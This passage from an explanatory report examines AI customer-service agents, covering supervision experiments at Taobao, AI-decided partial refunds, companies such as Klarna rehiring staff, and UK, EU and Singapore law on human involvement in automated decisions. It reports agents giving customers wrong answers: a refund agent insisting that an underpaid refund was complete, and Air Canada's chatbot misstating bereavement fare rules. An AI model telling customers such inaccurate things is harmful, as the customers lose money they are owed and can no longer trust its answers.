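The matching also makes emotional escalations look worse than they were. It pairs customers who started out alike, but the supervised group contains only those who later became frustrated, while many of their matches stayed calm. Some of the frustrated customers would have been unhappy with a human representative too, so the agent did not cause all of the 0.928-point gap. For chats that nobody took over, ratings fell by 0.858 points, which probably understates the agent's effect because many of the difficult cases had already left that group.

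In one example from the paper, a small refund mistake led to a takeover. A customer who had paid 653 yuan was refunded only 598. She asked why and sent a screenshot. The agent replied from its script that the refund had gone through and there was no issue. A representative then took over, found that the refund had left out a service fee, and refunded the rest.

The agent wrongly told a customer that she was owed nothing. It had checked whether the refund was complete but not whether the amount was right. An approval checkpoint on payments wouldn't have caught this, because the agent never proposed a payment. This kind of mistake needs either a check on refusals or an early takeover by a person.

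Software may judge frustration less reliably than the need for a person, which would complicate the obvious remedy of earlier alerts. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) tested an agent that questions customers and routes them to the right team. More than 90% of its handoffs were justified, and it made more than 90% of the handoffs it should have made. Automated and human ratings agreed in 76–92% of cases on objective questions, but in only about 60% on empathy and frustration. Instead of relying on tone, a company could alert a representative whenever a customer repeats a question or disputes an amount. In the refund example, this would have brought in a person before the agent gave its wrong answer.

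#### The chats left to people

Representatives who supervised the agent were also 1.8% faster than the control group at handling chats that the agent couldn't take, and their ratings for these chats were 0.091 points higher. They switched to other chats less often while a customer was waiting. Wang and colleagues conclude that the agent freed some of their attention for the harder cases.

Pay may have contributed, because Alibaba multiplied representatives' pay for these chats by a quality bonus but apparently paid only by volume for the standard chats. This gave supervisors a financial reason to move their attention to the harder chats. But pay can't explain why they made less effort after an emotional alert than after a technical one, since both kinds of chat paid the same.

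The small gain of 0.091 points applied to 94% of chats, and the much larger fall applied to the other 6%. Across all chats, the change in ratings was too small to distinguish from zero, and average duration fell by 3.2%. If both effects stayed the same size, average ratings would start to fall once the agent handled more than about 18% of chats. The gain might well grow as representatives had more time, so the true threshold could be higher.

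A company could have specialists supervise the agent, and they would probably step in sooner. But they would spend their days with customers the agent had already annoyed, and might lose touch with ordinary cases. In *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, from the Tuck School of Business, Lauren Lu, who worked on both Taobao studies, suggests extra training, incentives and recognition for these specialists.

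The models in both Taobao experiments date from 2024, and a current agent would surely need fewer technical escalations. But solving more problems may not raise its customer ratings. In the chats that nobody took over, the 2024 agent already matched human agents on repeat contacts and still got much lower ratings.

Bringing the person in sooner may help. The support system described earlier, which leaves doubtful steps to a representative before the customer sees a mistake, saved staff time without lowering support quality.

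### When AI decides the refund

*When AI Decides* tested the setup with the least human involvement, on nearly one million customers of an e-commerce platform. An AI system examined the evidence for a complaint and offered some customers a partial refund without requiring a return. For headphones with a small scratch, for example, it might offer $40 and let the customer keep them. Customers in the control group had to send the product back to get a full refund.

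The offers increased the platform's payouts but reduced the cost of processing returns. Customers who received them also bought more afterwards. Some showed signs of adjusting their behaviour to get more out of the policy, but the platform still gained overall. The paper's abstract gives the direction of each effect but not its size.

A shop can pay more in refunds and still lower its total costs. Suppose 100 customers receive a slightly flawed $20 phone case that the shop can't resell. Under the old policy, 20 of them return it. The shop pays $400 in refunds plus $8 per return for shipping and handling, or $560 in all. Under the new policy, it offers customers $6 without a return, 80 accept, and nobody returns the case. Refunds rise to $480, but the total cost falls by $80.

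Fourteen false claims of $6 would cancel the saving, and customers have more reason to make them when they can keep the product. Some of the extra purchases in the experiment might also have come from people who expected another partial refund. Both problems could grow as customers learn how the policy works, so a company that adopts it should keep a random group of customers on the old policy and compare how often each group complains over many months.

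The treatment group differed from the control group in three ways: AI made the offer, the refund was partial, and the customer kept the product. The result therefore doesn't show that AI makes better refund decisions than people. A representative who could offer the same $6 might have produced much of the same gain, though at a higher cost per case. Wu's *Data-Driven Research on Economic & Market Impacts of Technology* lists an earlier version of the paper from 2025, so the AI system is at least a year old.

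#### Evidence that nobody can inspect

When a shop gives a refund without requiring a return, a photo may be its only evidence of damage. *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (2026) reports interviews with 17 merchants and 13 platform workers who had dealt with refund fraud (one person belonged to both groups). They said the fraud had become more organised and that customers were using AI to fake evidence. Merchants checked the pictures using their own rules of thumb and general AI tools, but they found these checks increasingly ineffective. The interviews can't show how common such fraud is, because the researchers chose people who had experienced it.

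A reviewer looking at the same photo wouldn't necessarily do better, because the interviewees had trouble spotting edited pictures too. For an expensive product, asking the customer to return it may be a better safeguard than having a person approve the photo.

People who bear the cost of a refund seem to be stricter about it. Lin, in *Delegating Returnless Refund Authority to Sellers*, studied a platform that let its highly rated sellers decide whether to give refunds without requiring returns. These sellers rejected opportunistic requests more often than before and their service improved, but negotiation with customers increased. The platform didn't choose the sellers at random, so Lin compared how outcomes changed for sellers with and without the new authority. The finding may not apply to salaried reviewers, who lose nothing when they approve a bad claim.

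### Companies that brought people back

The Swedish payments company Klarna is the best-known example of a business that cut back on human service and then partly reversed the decision. In early 2024 it reported on the first month of an AI assistant that could manage refunds and returns. According to OpenAI, which supplied the technology, the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer-service chats. OpenAI also said that it was doing the work of 700 full-time representatives and that customers were as satisfied with it as with human representatives. Fortune (2024) reported that Klarna expected a financial benefit of $40 million.

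In 2025, Klarna began hiring representatives again. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had given too much weight to cost, which resulted in "lower quality" (Wilkins, *Company Regrets Replacing All Those Pesky Human Workers With AI*). He also said customers should always be able to reach a person.

That statement and the equal satisfaction in the first month could both be true, although they seem to conflict. An average across mostly simple questions can look fine while customers with difficult cases get poor service. Vedomosti's *ИИ-бумеранг* (2026), a round-up in a Russian business newspaper, describes Klarna's experience this way. In the Taobao results, the average for all supervised chats also hid a fall of almost a full point among frustrated customers.

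Klarna restored access to people for some cases while giving more of the routine work to AI. According to Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence helps Klarna double revenues with half the staff*, its AI was doing the work of 853 full-time staff by November 2025, more than before the change. The company's total workforce had fallen from about 5,500 to below 3,000 in three years, as it left many vacancies unfilled. In February 2026, CNA's *Sweden's Klarna surpasses $1 billion in fourth-quarter revenue* reported that a growing share of the remaining staff would support customers. Klarna hasn't published a comparison that would show how the added people affected customers.

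Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision much faster. In July 2025, it announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs because an AI system would answer calls and handle standard questions. Staff and their union pointed out that calls were increasing. In August, Vedomosti reports, the bank admitted that its assessment had been incomplete and offered the affected employees the chance to stay. The bank had expected fewer calls, though the AI system may not have caused the increase.

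It isn't known how common such reversals are. In a survey by the staffing firm Robert Half, 32% of 2,000 US hiring managers said their organisation had cut a role mainly because of AI or automation and later hired for the same role. Of those, 38% said the technology needed more human oversight or quality control than expected, according to IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire*. The survey covers many kinds of work besides customer service, and a staffing firm benefits when companies hire. The figure could also be too low, because companies have little reason to publicise these decisions, and an executive quoted in KSL's *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants* says some prefer to reverse them quietly.

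By 2023, the chatbot at Ingka Group, the largest IKEA franchisee, was handling about 47% of customer inquiries. Many of the remaining customers wanted help designing a room, so Ingka retrained about 8,500 call-centre employees as remote design consultants. PYMNTS's *IKEA Turned 8,500 Call Agents Into Design Consultants* (2026) puts the chatbot's savings at nearly €13 million, and the revenue from remote customer meetings at €1.3 billion by the end of the 2022 financial year. Some customers in those meetings would have bought furniture anyway, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

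## When does the law call for a human decision?

The law does not require a person to take part in most decisions about returns, but a company is generally responsible for its agent's mistakes whether or not an employee approved them. The rules differ between countries, and several are about to change.

### Who pays when an agent is wrong?

The best-known ruling, a small-claims tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), concerns a refund. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are cheaper tickets for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot's answer, quoted in the ruling, said that customers who had already travelled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel.

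Moffatt booked flights to Toronto and back at full price, applied within the 90 days and spent months asking for the difference. A representative eventually admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still didn't pay the refund.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Customers, he added, had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which $650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. (The damages seem to be $20 too low because of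 two slips in the arithmetic. The fares Moffatt paid add up to $1,640.36, not $1,630.36, and the bereavement fares with taxes and charges come to $969.48, not $979.48.)

The Air Canada ruling applies only to the parties, as IBTimes Australia's *AI Safety for Business* points out. The legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada didn't explain how its chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used a language model. The airline also relied on its contract terms but never produced them, so the ruling leaves open whether such terms could protect a company.

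Air Canada lost its case because a customer relied on a wrong answer from its chatbot. Requiring human approval for payments wouldn't have helped, because the chatbot never tried to make one. By the same reasoning, a shop could be liable if its agent told a customer that clearance headphones were returnable and she bought them for that reason. If the agent made the same mistake a week after the sale, she might lose only the return postage.

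In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces consumer law. Its guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), says businesses are responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. The guidance itself isn't binding, but the law behind it is, and fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover.

One of the CMA's examples is an agent that processes refunds but sometimes ignores the shop's extended returns period. If the headphone shop were in the UK, its customer could lose her refund this way. UK law gives online buyers 14 days after delivery to cancel. She wrote on day 17, so she depends on the shop's own 30-day policy. The CMA wants a "human in the loop", but for refunds it describes someone with suitable experience regularly reviewing the agent's exchanges, and it doesn't ask for a person to approve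 each refund.

### Decisions based solely on automated processing

The main European rule on human participation is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. A company can still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on the contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

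In 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22, partly to make the contract exception easier to use, so companies should check the current text.

Freshfields' *UK data reforms unpacked* notes that the UK used to have a very similar rule. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on February 5, 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards. A UK company may now let software make significant decisions alone in most cases, provided the company tells the person affected about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

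The UK rules remain stricter for sensitive data, such as health information. Suppose a customer tells a shop that she stopped answering its messages because she was in hospital, and the agent is deciding whether to close her account. If closing it would affect her significantly and the agent considers her illness, it generally can't decide alone without her explicit consent.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, published detailed draft guidance on these rules in March 2026. The final guidance was still outstanding in August, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. The new Information Commission took over the ICO's work on September 30, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

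### A refused refund and a closed account

Refusing the $240 refund may not count as an automated decision. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) excludes software that only applies a rule a person has set, such as a list of accepted payment cards. A refusal because the 30-day window has closed seems to fall under the same exclusion. But if the agent reviews the customer's past returns and refuses because they suggest fraud, it has evaluated her, so the refusal is an automated decision.

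Even then, losing $240 probably isn't significant for most customers. The ICO's examples of significant decisions include refusing credit and setting someone's welfare benefits. But the loss could be serious for a customer who needs the money for rent, and the ICO advises companies to apply the safeguards to everyone if they can't reliably tell who will be seriously affected by a decision.

A customer could also argue that refusing a refund has a legal effect because the shop owes her the money. This argument seems weak, because a wrongful refusal doesn't remove her right to the refund and she can still go to court. The ICO's draft doesn't discuss refunds specifically.

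Closing an account is more likely to be significant. The ICO says that freezing a bank account over suspected fraud can qualify. Losing a shop account usually matters less because the customer can shop elsewhere, but she may have store credit in it or use it to sell goods for a living. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to Uber drivers whose accounts the company had deactivated for suspected fraud. The drivers had lost access to work, and Uber hadn't shown that its employees played more than a symbolic part in the decisions.

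### When does a person's involvement count?

Under the ICO's draft, the reviewer should consider the relevant data, understand the system's limitations and have the authority to change the outcome, so an approval button alone doesn't prove that a person took part in a decision. The review has to happen before each decision takes effect. Checking a sample isn't enough, because nobody reviews the other decisions. The ICO also recommends keeping a record of what the reviewer did.

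An approval checkpoint can meet this standard if the reviewer sees the evidence and has time to consider it. A representative's supervision of three chats at once probably doesn't meet it for decisions she never examines.

Two cases in the same queue can differ legally because of how the reviewer handles them. In the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a hiring manager considers a successful candidate's score and profile, but rejects another candidate with a click because of a low automated score. The ICO suggests the rejection may lack meaningful involvement. The same problem arises when a reviewer examines account closures carefully in the morning and clicks through them in the afternoon. The experiments on approval fatigue suggest that this is a real risk.

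In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to deal with someone. A fraud score from an outside vendor might therefore count as the decision if a shop's staff nearly always follow it.

The UK Act supports this reading because it sets a looser test for the intelligence services than for companies. An intelligence service's decision is not entirely automated if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". For companies, the Act requires "meaningful human involvement". A reviewer's unused power to refuse would seem to pass the looser test but not the stricter one.

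Human involvement is harder to assess when an agent makes many choices in one case. According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), the ICO expects companies to assess the whole workflow, since human input at one point isn't necessarily enough. If the agent selects the evidence and labels the customer a fraud risk, a person who only approves the wording of the account closure email hasn't decided whether to close the account.

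Shoosmiths' *Humans in the Lead* (2026), a legal report for London's local councils, explains that human review has two roles. It helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and it becomes a duty when a significant decision is solely automated. The ICO calls the first "human involvement" and the second "human intervention".

Human intervention happens after the decision, when the customer asks for it. ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) recommends giving the reviewer all the data the system used, along with anything the customer adds. The company must respond within a month, or within three if the request is complex. A UK shop could therefore let its agent close accounts without prior human approval, as long as it explained each decision and offered a real review. The ICO also recommends monitoring how often reviewers change decisions, because frequent reversals may indicate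 a fault in the system.

### Can a customer insist on speaking to a person?

A right to speak to a representative is different from a right to have a person review a decision. The CMA's guidance on agents doesn't mention a general right to speak to a person, but it warns businesses not to make it hard for customers to exercise other rights.

Some laws give customers a right to deal with a person. An EU directive, which member states had to apply from June 2026, gives this right to customers buying financial services at a distance from companies that use chatbots or similar tools. They can ask for a person before signing a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. The directive wouldn't cover a purchase of headphones. Spain's customer-service law of December 2025 covers more kinds of business and bars large companies from relying on automated service alone.

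Article 22 requires a human reviewer who can change the decision. A representative who can only read out the agent's refusal does not meet this requirement, though they might satisfy a right to speak to someone.

### Does the EU AI Act apply to refunds?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. High-risk uses include hiring, assessing people's creditworthiness and deciding who gets public benefits. Ordinary refund handling isn't on the list, so the oversight duty doesn't apply to it. The duty could apply if a company also used the agent to assess whether customers were creditworthy enough to pay in instalments. The law firm Stevens & Bolton notes that the Act doesn't expressly address agents, so its application depends on how a company uses the system.

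Even for a high-risk system, Article 14 of the EU AI Act generally requires that people be able to understand, override and stop the system, but not that they approve every output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people usually have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

A refund agent does fall under the Act's transparency rules. Customers must know that they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious.

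### What official guidance says about checkpoints

Singapore's 2026 framework deals with approval most directly. This IMDA guidance recommends checkpoints for payments and other irreversible actions. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the government's announcement, says organisations should make people accountable by "defining significant checkpoints at which human approval is required". According to Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework*, the framework also recommends regular audits and monitoring, because reviewers may trust the agent too much. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* describes it as a best-practice guide, so ignoring it isn't in itself illegal.

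In October 2026, the UK regulator set out its current expectations for agents and asked companies for evidence. Legal 500 reports that the regulator wants companies to choose an agent's level of autonomy deliberately and to set approval thresholds in proportion to what the agent can do with personal data. It also lists human approval for high-risk actions among the methods companies are starting to use.

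Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, points out that the document isn't binding but will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. Courts will have to take that code into account, though it probably won't take effect before 2027. After the call for evidence closed, Malcolm (2026), writing for the regulator in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, promised guidance on agents in spring 2027.

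| Source | Status | Human role |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | EU law | A person takes a meaningful part in significant decisions, unless an exception applies |
| GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | UK law | A person reviews a significant automated decision if the customer asks |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | EU law, for high-risk systems only | People can override and stop the system |
| ICO on automated decisions | UK draft guidance | For a decision to count as human, a person reviews it before it takes effect |
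| CMA on agents | UK guidance on existing law | Someone regularly reviews refund exchanges |
| Singapore's framework | Guidance | A person approves actions at checkpoints the company defines |
| ICO's call for evidence | UK consultation, now closed | Approval thresholds match the risk |

### Who may authorise a supplier's payment?

Article 22 protects people, not companies, so it rarely affects supplier invoices. In the United States, the main rules on payment controls apply to companies that report to the securities regulator, chiefly those listed on a stock exchange. Section 13(b)(2)(B) of the Securities Exchange Act requires controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow "management's general or specific authorization".

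That wording allows approval by rule, so the section doesn't require a person to approve each payment. A manager who approves one $4,000 invoice gives specific authorisation, while a policy of paying every invoice under $5,000 that matches its order and goods receipt can be a general authorisation.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify the company's financial reports and their responsibility for its internal controls. Management must also assess the company's controls over financial reporting every year, and at larger companies an outside auditor must report on them too. The Act doesn't prescribe how to divide the steps of a payment between people and software. Companies usually base segregation of duties on a framework such as COSO's.

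Neither law settles whether an agent's own judgment can serve as the approval. US auditing standards allow auditors to test a fully automated control less in later years if the program hasn't changed and the controls around it still work. This approach suits a fixed rule for matching invoices, but it is harder to apply to a language model because the model may treat the same invoice differently on two occasions and its vendor may update it.

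The company also has to follow the controls it has adopted. If its policy requires a manager to approve payments above $10,000 and an agent approves a $12,000 invoice instead, the control has failed even if the company owed the full amount.
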